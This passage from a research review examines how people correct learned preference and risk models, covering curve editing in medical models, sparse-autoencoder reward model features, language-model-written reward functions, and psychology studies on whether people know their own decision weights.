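Here b is a constant and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at the patient's value of attribute 1. In a preference model, the weight times the rating scale gives a curve of this kind. Stretching the curve vertically changes the weight, and flattening part of it changes the rating scale. However, the models in this study predict a patient's risk and do not rank options by what anyone prefers.

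The user loads a fitted model and a sample of cases, selects a stretch of a curve and picks a tool. She can drag the stretch up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it or set it to zero. Another tool makes the smallest changes needed for the stretch to rise or fall without reversing direction. For example, if four neighbouring steps have heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the second and third cover 30 and 10 patients, the tool can make the curve rise by replacing 0.5 and 0.3 with their average weighted by patient numbers, 0.45. It leaves the other two steps unchanged.

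A well-known fault in a pneumonia model shows why someone might want to edit a model directly. The model was fitted to data on 14,199 patients and predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. They probably did better because doctors treated them sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could then deny people with asthma the care that had protected them. On a call with a physician, a machine learning researcher set the effect of asthma in the model to zero.

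Setting the asthma curve to zero leaves the other curves unchanged. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model might not have worked as well, because attributes that tend to accompany asthma could have absorbed its effect, which would have made the fault harder to see.

The team also changed the curve for age. Predicted risk dropped sharply after 100, so they raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on the sample of 5,000 fell by only 0.0004, or two patients, but the edit affected only 28. The tool reports accuracy separately for the affected patients, which makes such a change easier to notice. It also lists the attributes on which those patients differ most from everyone else. In this case, they were disproportionately women. A log records every edit with its reason, and the user can undo any of them.

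A second model, fitted to data on 26,564 children, predicted whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is more relevant to learned preferences because it learned from doctors' past decisions and could reproduce their habits. For example, the predicted risk dipped for temperatures of 103 to 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. A physician removed the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.

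Some of the edits expressed values as well as medical knowledge. The model's predicted risk fell again when a child's blood pressure was far below normal for their age. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk for this range anyway, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. That may be sensible, but a colleague with the same medical knowledge and less tolerance for false alarms could draw a different curve. In a preference model, where the curve is supposed to represent somebody's values, an editor needs to record whether a change reflects her knowledge or her values.

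Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. All seven gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, though they had volunteered through the message board of the software library that hosts it. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five thought this made sense because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first.

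Nobody measured whether the edited medical models led to better care. Accuracy on past data cannot show this, because patients with asthma died less often in the records, and removing that effect should make the model fit the records worse. A preference model would have the same problem. If an expert corrects a bias that runs through all the recorded choices, her correction will lower the model's accuracy on held-out choices from the same source.

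### Changing the weight of a named feature

Curves are easy to edit when each attribute has a name. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots are harder to edit. A language model turns a question and a proposed answer into thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and the reward is typically a weighted sum of them. A person could change any of the weights, but she wouldn't know what the corresponding activation represented.

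Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, try to give her something she can recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The researchers took activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, at the ends of sentences from 50 million web texts. The dictionary for their smaller model has 49,152 features, and the network can use at most 144 of them at a time. This limit encourages features that each correspond to a single idea, but does not guarantee them.

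They then built a reward model, called SARM, on top of the dictionary. It computes the reward as the usual weighted sum, using the strength of each feature instead of a rating. They fitted the weights with the Bradley–Terry model to about 80,000 comparisons between answers. To name the features, they asked another language model, GPT-4o, to describe what the passages that activated each feature had in common.

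Changing a feature's weight alters the reward only for answers that activate the feature. To test this, the researchers found the feature that best distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones in a labelled data set, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in a separate benchmark. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of rewards for everything else hardly changed.

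This method comes closer than the others here to correcting a learned preference weight, but the researchers tested only one edit, and no expert made it. They chose the feature by its statistics, so the test does not show that a person reading the labels would have picked the right feature. The comparison group mixed the rejected answers to safety questions with all the answers on other topics. If the edit had also raised the reward for some unsafe answers, this large pool could have hidden the increase.

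Feature labels can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. GPT-4o described one feature with a negative weight as derogatory, offensive or illegal content. The passages that activate it include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on using aliases to avoid attention. Weakening the penalty to make the model less harsh on jokes would also make it more lenient towards such advice. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on a stock closing line that invites further questions, so increasing its weight might reward politeness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people want.

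*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how far to trust such descriptions. The researchers asked GPT-4o why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tested its explanations by rewriting the answers. For instance, if the model rewards concrete examples, adding some to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing them from the winning answer should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Explanations from models the researchers trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48 percent of the time. Although some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting, and these explanations concerned whole answers instead of single features, a plausible description from a language model is weak grounds for changing a weight.

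An editor could apply the same test to a label before using it. She would write pairs of answers that differ only in the labelled quality, check that the feature responds to the difference, and then look for unrelated answers whose rewards also change. SARM's accuracy on the standard benchmark was 73.6, against 72.5 for the best rival in the comparison, which shows that named features need not make a reward model worse. This result is not evidence about whether editing those features improves the model.

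### Turning a request into a formula

A policymaker may not want to handle weights or curves. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that promotes preventive care for pregnant women, has a limited number of calls from health workers. It allocates them with a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a method for dividing a limited resource among many people whose circumstances change whether or not they receive it. A reward function defines which results count and by how much, so someone has to rewrite it if the organisation's priorities change.

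Behari, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, propose using a language model to turn a policymaker's plain-language request into a reward function. The language model, Gemini Pro in their demonstration, writes the function as code, then revises it based on simulated outcomes under that function. They report that requests alone were enough to shift the simulated outcomes.

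An invented example shows why the simulation matters. A call raises the chance that a woman keeps up with the programme by 30 percentage points if she lives near a clinic and by 20 if she lives far away. When every woman counts equally, the calls go to those who live nearby. The policymaker asks for some priority for remote women, and the language model gives them a weight of 1.2. A call to a remote woman now counts as 1.2 × 20 = 24, which is still less than 30, so the same women get the calls. With any weight above 1.5, remote women come first for every call. The code looks reasonable in both cases, and the policymaker can see the difference only in the simulated calls.

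The request is also ambiguous. "Some priority" could mean more calls, equal results or a guaranteed share, and each needs a different formula. Because the language model both interprets the request and revises the code, it could misinterpret the request and then refine the wrong function. The policymaker would need to see the simulated results herself, preferably next to those from another interpretation.

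The demonstration did not test real outreach or the correction of learned weights. People write this kind of reward function to state goals, but the approach could also work for a preference model if the language model started from the fitted formula and proposed a change to it. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, people instead edited written descriptions of what a model had inferred about them.

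### What simulated users cannot show

The ARMMAN simulation replaces the women who receive calls, while the brachytherapy simulations replace the person making the correction, which hides more of what could go wrong. Chen and colleagues gave each simulated user fixed bounds and weights, then generated that user's preferences from the same type of formula that the software was trying to fit. A method that fails under these conditions is probably not worth trying on people. Success shows that the update works for someone whose preferences the formula can express exactly.

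Clinicians may not start with fixed preferences. In the paper's account, a clinician who finds that 95 percent coverage brings the bladder dose close to its limit may lower her target. The update treats her old and new targets as noisy reports of one constant value. If she says 95 once and then 93 three times, and the software weights all four statements equally, it estimates 93.5, although she now wants 93.

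The simulated users' errors were small and random, so they tended to cancel out, but people's errors often lean in one direction. *Anchoring*, for instance, is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Suppose the clinician's true target is 93, but a slider's starting position keeps drawing her to 94. With the standard deviations of 2 used earlier, her opening statement and fifteen more would leave the software with an estimate of 94 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each answer reduces the standard deviation, but the estimate stays 1 too high.

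If a user leaves every bound unchanged, the software treats this as agreement and increases the confidence level of its current estimates. But a tired clinician may leave the bounds unchanged just to finish, unlike a simulated user, which does so only when its rules call for it.

The researchers' measure of confidence has a similar flaw. They divide the round in which a good option first appeared by the round in which the person stopped, assuming that confident people stop soon after finding something good. Chen and colleagues concede that tired or hurried workers may also stop early. A slower method can even score higher. Someone who sees a good image in round 1 and stops in round 2 scores 0.5, while someone who first sees one in round 8 and stops in round 10 scores 0.8.

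Simulated users never misread the display. The Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a quiz on the instructions, but needed only three correct answers out of five. Bounds beat the other methods on the confidence measure only after workers had used bounds for four trials in a row, and workers did not use any other method for four trials in a row.

Researchers could build some of these faults into their simulations by including users who change their minds, drift towards the starting value or stop answering carefully after ten minutes. That would show which errors a method can tolerate. Researchers would still have to watch people use the tool to learn how large the errors are and how often they occur together.

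## Laboratory studies of whether people know their own weights

A simulated user can move a bound towards the right value because its programmers have given it that value, but a physician who raises a weight from 0.1 to 0.3 has to come up with the new value. Psychologists have long studied whether people can say how much each attribute counts in their decisions, mainly by comparing the weights people state with the weights their judgements imply.

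The usual method is *policy capturing*. As in bootstrapping, a researcher fits a weighted sum to a judge's responses to many cases, but then compares the *inferred weights* with the judge's *stated weights*, which the judge might give by dividing 100 points among the attributes. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for a study of physicians' treatment decisions, cautions that such a formula can predict judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

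Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that judges repeatedly overstated their reliance on minor attributes and understated their reliance on a few major ones. A judge might divide 100 points among four attributes as 35, 25, 20 and 20 when a regression on her decisions implies 70, 20, 5 and 5. If she then edited a model that had captured her decisions well, she would shift weight from the attribute she uses most to those she hardly uses.

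Some of the mismatch may come from the ambiguity of the word "importance". Suppose a physician says that a percentage point of remission matters twice as much to her as a percentage point of sexual dysfunction, and her choices match what she says. Among the five drugs in Emma's table, the chance of remission varies by only 7 points and the risk of sexual dysfunction by 22. With weights of 1 and 0.5, remission can change a score by up to 7 points and sexual dysfunction by up to 11. A researcher who measures importance by the effect on the scores will therefore report that sexual dysfunction matters more to her.

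### What doctors say and what they prescribe

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995), 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England, rated 130 imaginary patients for cholesterol-lowering drugs. The patients differed on 13 attributes. The doctors' stated weights corresponded moderately to the inferred ones, and the doctors tended to overrate certain attributes. They also agreed with one another more in their stated weights than in their inferred weights.

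Perhaps doctors who have read the same guidelines describe the same policy but prescribe differently. If so, a panel of experts could agree on a correction that matches none of their actual prescribing. However, random error would also make the inferred weights differ between doctors, and with ten cases per attribute, that error is considerable.

People may recognise their weights more easily than they can state them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, followed up their 1989 experiment, in which student judges looked for their own policy among those of other people. Many students could pick it out, even though studies of stated weights had suggested that people had little insight. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 British family doctors, who were no better at identifying the policy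 they had stated than the one a regression had inferred from their prescribing. These results modestly support letting an expert choose among several complete sets of weights instead of typing in numbers.

A doctor may also use different weights for different judgements. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, 28 Irish family doctors judged patients with chronic back pain. They gave more weight to mobility and current pain when they rated how severe a case was, and more to the patient's motivation when they rated the risk of future disability. Anyone who asks a doctor to correct a weight therefore has to say which judgement the formula is for.

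People who know their own weights perfectly can still predict outcomes poorly, because the weights themselves may be wrong. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared the weights inferred from nurses' judgements with a model based on how the attributes actually relate to a patient's risk. On paper cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature.

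### People who choose for themselves

The most favourable evidence on self-knowledge comes from everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 Americans for each of three experiments. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine attributes, and then reported the weights they thought they had used. The correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged .80 and .86 in the two experiments on homes and .57 in the one on films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of .44.

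About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without people who relied on only one attribute, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues also fitted formulas for common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and found that only 40 percent of people used the full weighted sum. If a researcher fits the wrong formula, an accurate self-report can look mistaken.

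Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' reports correlated less with the fitted weights than the choosers' own reports did, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. The choosers apparently did more than infer their weights from their own choices. However, the study measured accuracy against the fitted weights, so this comparison cannot show that people know anything about their weights that a fitted model has missed.

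The conditions were good for introspection, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose and asked for the weights soon afterwards. A physician who looks at a model of last year's prescriptions has neither advantage. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves, reliably predicted it. A designer therefore can't find good editors by asking people how confident they are.

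Farber (2026), a student thesis on food, reports a much worse result. Only 12.9 percent of 471 people named the same top attribute as their choices implied, barely more than the 11 percent expected from guessing among the nine attributes. But each person made only 27 choices, three per attribute. The top attribute inferred from so little data could easily be wrong, so the thesis is weak evidence that people misjudged their own weights.

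### Showing judges their own weights

People who can't state their weights might still make better judgements if they are shown them. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed *cognitive feedback*, which gives people information about the weights involved in a task instead of only the right answers. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback produced better judgements than right answers alone when the task description didn't indicate how the task worked.

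A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor distinguished three kinds of information that cognitive feedback can include. *Task information* tells people how each attribute relates to the outcome. *Cognitive information* tells them how they have been weighting the attributes. *Functional validity information* tells them how their judgements relate to the task, such as how closely those judgements follow the outcome. The review suggested that task information accounted for the improvements from cognitive feedback.

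Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested whether feedback helped 133 undergraduates predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week after their first predictions, the students received feedback or none and repeated the task. Those who received task information predicted more accurately than those who received no feedback. Students who saw only their own weights did no better than those who received no feedback, and adding these weights to the task information brought no further gain.

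Each group had only about 27 students, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates and again found that task information was necessary. Whether the students saw numbers or graphs, and how much explanation they got, made little difference.

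The result makes sense for a prediction task, because a student who learns that she gives one statistic 60 percent of the weight still doesn't know whether it should get 60 or 20. Similarly, a physician who sees her inferred weights doesn't learn which side effects lead patients to stop treatment. If her corrections are supposed to improve outcomes, she also needs follow-up data.

These experiments are less informative about fidelity. The students made predictions about baseball, which could be checked against right answers, whereas a person who looks at a model of her own preferences may already have the relevant knowledge. The students also made new predictions by hand instead of correcting a formula, so they could understand the feedback and still apply it inconsistently.

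### Preferences that the question helps to create

All the comparisons so far assume that a person has weights before anyone asks about them. Slovic disputed this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often work out a preference when they need one, and that how they do so depends on the question.

An experiment published by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in 1988 shows the problem. People considered two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When asked to choose, 67 percent took the costlier programme. Other people saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 percent of them gave a figure that implied a preference for the costlier one.

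The more expensive programme prevents 70 more casualties for $43 million more, or about $614,000 each. Most people's choices implied that preventing a casualty is worth more than that, but nearly everyone's matching answers implied that it is worth less. A model fitted to pairwise choices would therefore give cost less weight than people would if asked to name an exchange rate. If an official "corrected" the fitted weight by naming an exchange rate, the difference could reflect the change of question. Similarly, formulas that use the same weights for rating snack foods and for choosing between them fit people's behaviour worse than formulas that allow the weights to differ.

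Anchoring can also affect people's answers. In an experiment published by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2003, business students said whether they would buy products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with above-median digits offered 57 to 107 percent more, depending on the product. Later replications with ordinary goods found much weaker anchoring, so these percentages don't reliably predict how far a displayed weight would shift an expert's answer.

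Most students, whatever their digits, offered more for a wireless keyboard than for a wireless trackball. People can thus give consistent answers that all depend on an arbitrary starting point. Even if an expert's corrected weights fit together well, the first number she saw may still have influenced them all.

### Asking the same question again

If people construct their weights anew each time they answer, their answers to a repeated question should vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order.

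In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time when almost everyone agreed on the better candidate, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three pairs of candidates that divided the participants. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time will answer the same question differently in two sittings about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24).

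That doesn't prove her weights changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when one option leads by 1.8 units, a person with fixed weights chooses it 86 percent of the time. Participants wavered most on pairs with similar fitted scores, as the model predicts. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in the weights by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an imaginary judge who always followed the same rules. The results below are for logistic regression, which is closest to the preference models described earlier.

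| Models compared | Same prediction, first study | Same prediction, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary judge with fixed rules, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all their sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |

In the second study, models of the imaginary judge disagreed on 10.7 percent of pairs, only because 60 choices are too few to determine the judge's rules exactly. Models of the same real person disagreed on 17.3 percent, so about three fifths of the apparent change could be fitting error. Some of the rest may be ordinary inconsistency, since real people sometimes choose at random and the imaginary judge never did.

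Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about five percentage points more than with other people. But the models used to compare different people were fitted to choices from every session, so they contained less fitting error. If each model had been fitted to the same number of choices, the gap would probably have been wider.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with eight attributes and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −.12). Random error alone would not depend on the interval, so this is better evidence that some people's weights changed. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both least stable, a model fitted to one session became less accurate over later questions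 in three of four tests.

Others relied increasingly on their most important attribute. They may have settled on what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and wanted a quicker way through 60 pairs. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right, even though a designer would want to learn from the first kind of change and ignore the second.

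Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each attribute had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the inferred weights among people who gave the most stable answers. Those people used few attributes but reported using more, much as Slovic and Lichtenstein had described. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), but it is a reason not to assume that people who choose consistently can describe their weights well.

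In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), from the same research group, four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents mattered. Another began to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. That participant's weight on working hours then had a different meaning, which an editor could not tell from the number alone.

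The participants in these studies were lay people with no stake in the decision. Transplant physicians may have firmer views because they have faced such cases, but neither study tested them.

### Do different methods give the same weights?

If a person has settled weights, different ways of asking should recover roughly the same ones. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, had the materials for such a test. In an online survey, 123 people in Germany imagined having a severe progressive disease, with three treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how patients take them. Each person tried five methods:

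- *direct weighting*, which means dividing 100 points among the attributes
- *best–worst scaling*, which means picking the most and least important attribute from a small set
- *PAPRIKA*, a series of pairwise comparisons between treatments that differ on two attributes
- *time trade-off*, which asks how many years of life a person would give up for full health
- *standard gamble*, which asks what risk of immediate death she would accept for a chance of full health

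People felt best able to express their preferences with PAPRIKA, which they rated 4.0 out of 5, against 3.3 for direct weighting and 3.1 for best–worst scaling. They found direct weighting slightly less complex. Fusiak and colleagues compared people's opinions of the methods, not the weights the methods produced. The ratings can help in choosing an interface that patients will accept, but they can't show which method represents preferences most faithfully. On Slovic's account, a series of comparisons might feel more expressive because it helped people form a preference.

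### Which weight is the error?

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that comparing stated and inferred weights involves two attempts to recover a policy, one from the judgements and one from the judge's description. Either attempt can fail, so when the weights disagree, the inferred ones are not necessarily correct, even though actions seem more reliable than words.

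In the notation used for blending weights, the stated weight is w + f and the inferred weight is w + e. If the errors are independent, the squared gap between the two weights averages T + s², which is 0.0308 with the earlier values of 0.0208 for T and 0.0100 for s². Swapping those values gives the same total but makes the stated weight more accurate than the inferred one. The size of the gap therefore can't show which weight to trust.

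Fitting the model to two separate batches of choices would help separate T from s². If each batch is as large as the original, the squared gap between the two fits averages 2s², so half of it estimates the random error in the inferred weight. Subtracting that estimate from T + s² leaves T, the part due to the stated weight, provided that the fit has no bias. An attribute missing from the model would distort both fits in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

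A question can reveal more when a person's stated and inferred weights predict different answers. Suppose a physician's choices imply a weight of 0.1 on sexual dysfunction, but she says it should be 0.3. A researcher could offer her two drugs that are otherwise identical. Drug A has a 46 percent chance of remission and a 25 percent risk of sexual dysfunction, and drug B has a 43 percent chance and a 10 percent risk. If a drug's score is its chance of remission minus the weight times the risk, a weight of 0.1 favours A by 43.5 to 42.0, a weight of 0.3 favours B by 40.0 to 38.5, and the drugs tie at a weight of 0.2.

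If she repeatedly chooses A before seeing either weight, the model has described her behaviour correctly, but it may not describe what she wants. When she learns of the conflict, she might say that A really is better, in which case 0.3 was a misstatement. Or she might say that she has been prioritising remission out of habit and should have chosen B. In that case 0.3 is a valid correction, even though using it will make the model worse at predicting her past choices.

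If Slovic is right, her answer may create the weight instead of revealing one she already had. There would then be no earlier value to check it against, so any reason to rely on it would have to come from how she reached it. She should understand how each weight would affect patients, and she should give much the same answer a week later, when the screen starts from a different number.

Emma may also keep giving different answers when the question is asked differently. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 would then describe her preferences better than any single weight. The range matters because it includes the weight, about 0.12, at which venlafaxine overtakes sertraline. A system that kept the range could show her both drugs and let her choose.

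## Experiments in which people edit what a model inferred about them

Wojtowicz and colleagues gave people an easier task than stating weights from scratch, which requires putting numbers on preferences they may never have described. After each choice, the software displayed in plain words what it had inferred, and people could accept or change it. The participants were members of the public recruited through the website Prolific, not domain experts, and they corrected models of their own preferences. The experiments therefore directly test the correction of a learned model, but not whether a physician or an official would improve a model of somebody else's preferences.

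### From 4,096 numbers to ten names

Nobody could edit the 4,096 nameless numbers that describe each option in this system. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a second language model to find ten attributes with names, in five stages:

1. A program drew 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. For each pair, the language model wrote five reasons why someone might prefer the first option and five for the second, such as a taste for slow-building tension.
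3. The language model merged these reasons into about 50 themes and condensed the themes into ten attributes, each with a description of its low and high ends.
4. It then compared pairs of options on each attribute (which film is funnier?). It judged every pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model turned the verdicts into scores.
5. A regression found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicted the scores for each attribute.

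For films, the attributes included emotional depth, action and humour. For moral dilemmas, they included moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

The software then *projects* each choice onto these attributes, replacing the 4,096 differences between two options with ten. It has only ten weights to fit, and an irrelevant difference such as alphabetical order can no longer receive its own weight. This reduces under-determination, but the ten attributes account for only about 15 percent of the variation among the options. Someone who picks films by their director has no attribute to edit, because the language model did not list the director as an attribute and participants could not add any.

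### Two ways to edit

After each choice, the software showed statements about the three attributes on which the options differed most, relative to each attribute's range. Each statement used one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films and from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas. Someone who picked a violent thriller over a comedy might read that she loves action and prefers to skip humour.

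The level depended only on that one choice. If a participant usually loves comedies but wanted a thriller that evening, the statement about humour would be wrong even though the software had interpreted her choice correctly. Participants were therefore correcting how the software interpreted single choices. They saw the fitted weights only at the end, when they could no longer change them.

One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could move it to any of the five levels. A removal counted as indifference, even when the participant meant that her preference was the opposite. Suppose the levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (the study took its values from the data), and a participant sees "love", "like" and "love" for action after three choices. If she affirms the first two and removes the third, her average is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. If she can instead change the third to "aren't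 into", her average is (2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.67.

### Edits as a prior

These averages become the prior. The software first rescales them to match the overall size of the weights fitted to the choices alone, so the edits affect the ratios between weights more than their size. It then finds the weights that minimize

−log(probability of the choices) + (λ/2)·Σwₖ² + (μ/2)·Σ(wₖ − mₖ)²

Here wₖ is the weight on attribute k and mₖ is its value from the edits. The first term is small when the weights fit the choices well. The second pulls each weight towards zero with strength λ. The third pulls each weight towards its edited value with strength μ, so the edits have no effect when μ is zero.

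For a single weight, ignoring λ, the result is approximately a blend in which the edits' share is μ/(H + μ), where H measures how much information the choices contain about that weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between options that differ by one unit on the attribute adds at most ¼ to H. If μ is 2 and each choice adds the full ¼, the edits' share is about 62 percent after five choices, 29 percent after 20 and 9 percent after 80. Unlike the fixed share k discussed earlier, this share shrinks as choices accumulate.

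A designer can't tell from μ alone whether a prior is strong or weak, though, because that also depends on the units. If the options differ by only half a unit, each choice adds a quarter as much to H, and the edits still have a 62 percent share after 20 choices.

### What the edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered two studies, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third of each sample did nothing else, a third also affirmed or removed statements, and a third also chose levels. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20.

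For people who only chose, the researchers compared the ten named attributes with ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. For the editors, they compared named attributes with and without the edits. The table gives the gains in percentage points. "Live" results use the software's settings during the experiment. "Tuned" results use settings that the researchers chose afterwards on four fifths of the participants and tested on the rest.

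| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named attributes against random combinations | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirm or remove, against named attributes alone | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choose a level, against named attributes alone | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The largest gains came from naming the attributes, before anyone edited anything. However, these gains were measured against random combinations, which are a weak baseline. The researchers also tested the ten combinations along which the options vary most, found by principal components analysis. The named attributes predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the attributes readable did not reduce accuracy.

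The gains from editing are smaller. An improvement of 4.5 points is one more correct prediction in every 22, and 2.3 points is one in 43. On dilemmas, affirming scored 2.2 points higher than choosing levels, but the reported effect sizes imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for that difference, so it could easily be chance. On films, choosing levels scored 3.3 points higher, which is nearly three standard errors. Perhaps film choices misrepresent people's tastes more often, which would make it useful to reverse a statement instead of only deleting it.

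It is also unclear how much of the gain came from people's edits. Someone who affirms every statement still produces a prior, which is roughly the average of the differences between her chosen and rejected options. That crude average might improve a fit to 20 choices by itself, much as equal weights can outperform fitted ones in small samples. There was no comparison with a prior made from the software's unedited statements.

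Wojtowicz and colleagues also do not state whether they left a choice's edits out of the prior when they predicted that choice. The software's statement depended on which option the person had picked, so including those edits would leak part of the answer. Each attribute came up only about six times per person, so one such edit could noticeably affect the prediction. Affirming produced no gain on films, which suggests that any such leak did not inflate the results much there.

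### Profiles that people preferred

After the 20 choices, editors saw two profiles of themselves in random order, one from the model with their edits and one from the model without them. Each profile had bars for the attributes they valued most and least. Editors rated which profile was more accurate on a six-point scale, scored so that zero meant no preference and positive numbers favoured the edited profile. The average score on dilemmas was 0.47 for affirming and 0.64 for choosing levels. On films, it was 1.07 for affirming and 1.37 for choosing levels.

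People who affirmed statements about films clearly preferred a profile that predicted their choices no better. They judged profiles made with the live settings, under which neither kind of edit reliably improved predictions for films. Nobody rated a profile from the tuned model that gained 2.6 points, so the gap between endorsement and accuracy is wider than the tuned results suggest.

A participant who has repeatedly removed "love" from action will recognise a profile that ranks action low. Her preference for that profile is useful evidence that the software recorded her edits, but she would prefer it even if she were wrong about herself. She may instead be right about her general taste, and a more accurate profile might still predict her 20 choices no better, because those choices partly reflect her mood or a favourite actor. The ratings can't show which of these is the case.

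Participants also rated one prediction from each model, on pairs of options where the two models usually disagreed. They rated the edited model's predictions higher in all four groups, by 0.43 to 0.81 points on a six-point scale. These ratings are better evidence of fidelity because they concern particular options instead of a general description of the participant. But participants saw the predicted choice before making their own, and the two predictions concerned different pairs. Someone who has just told the software that she loves emotional films may find it plausible that she would pick one, even if she would have picked something else unprompted.

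### How strongly to count the edits

The edits helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. Wojtowicz and colleagues refitted each model to one choice, then two, and so on. The model with edits started well ahead of the one without, and the two converged as choices accumulated, as expected, because the prior has less influence when there are more data. This makes editing attractive for a patient who will answer five questions but not fifty. However, every edited choice required three extra judgements, and the researchers compared the models at equal numbers of choices, not equal time. Using the editing time to collect a few more choices might have helped as much.

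In the live experiments, μ was 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose these values to give cautious previews, but conclude that the pull towards the edits was too strong. In the tuned analysis of dilemmas, the selected value was nearly always between 0.01 and 1. For films, the best values in a separate search were 0.01 for affirming and 0.10 for choosing levels.

Affirming on dilemmas is an exception. The best μ in that search was 5, higher than the live setting, but with a prior that used the direction of each statement and ignored its level. People may know which way an attribute counts for them better than how much it counts, which would justify trusting the stated direction strongly and the stated amount only weakly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same people they scored it on.

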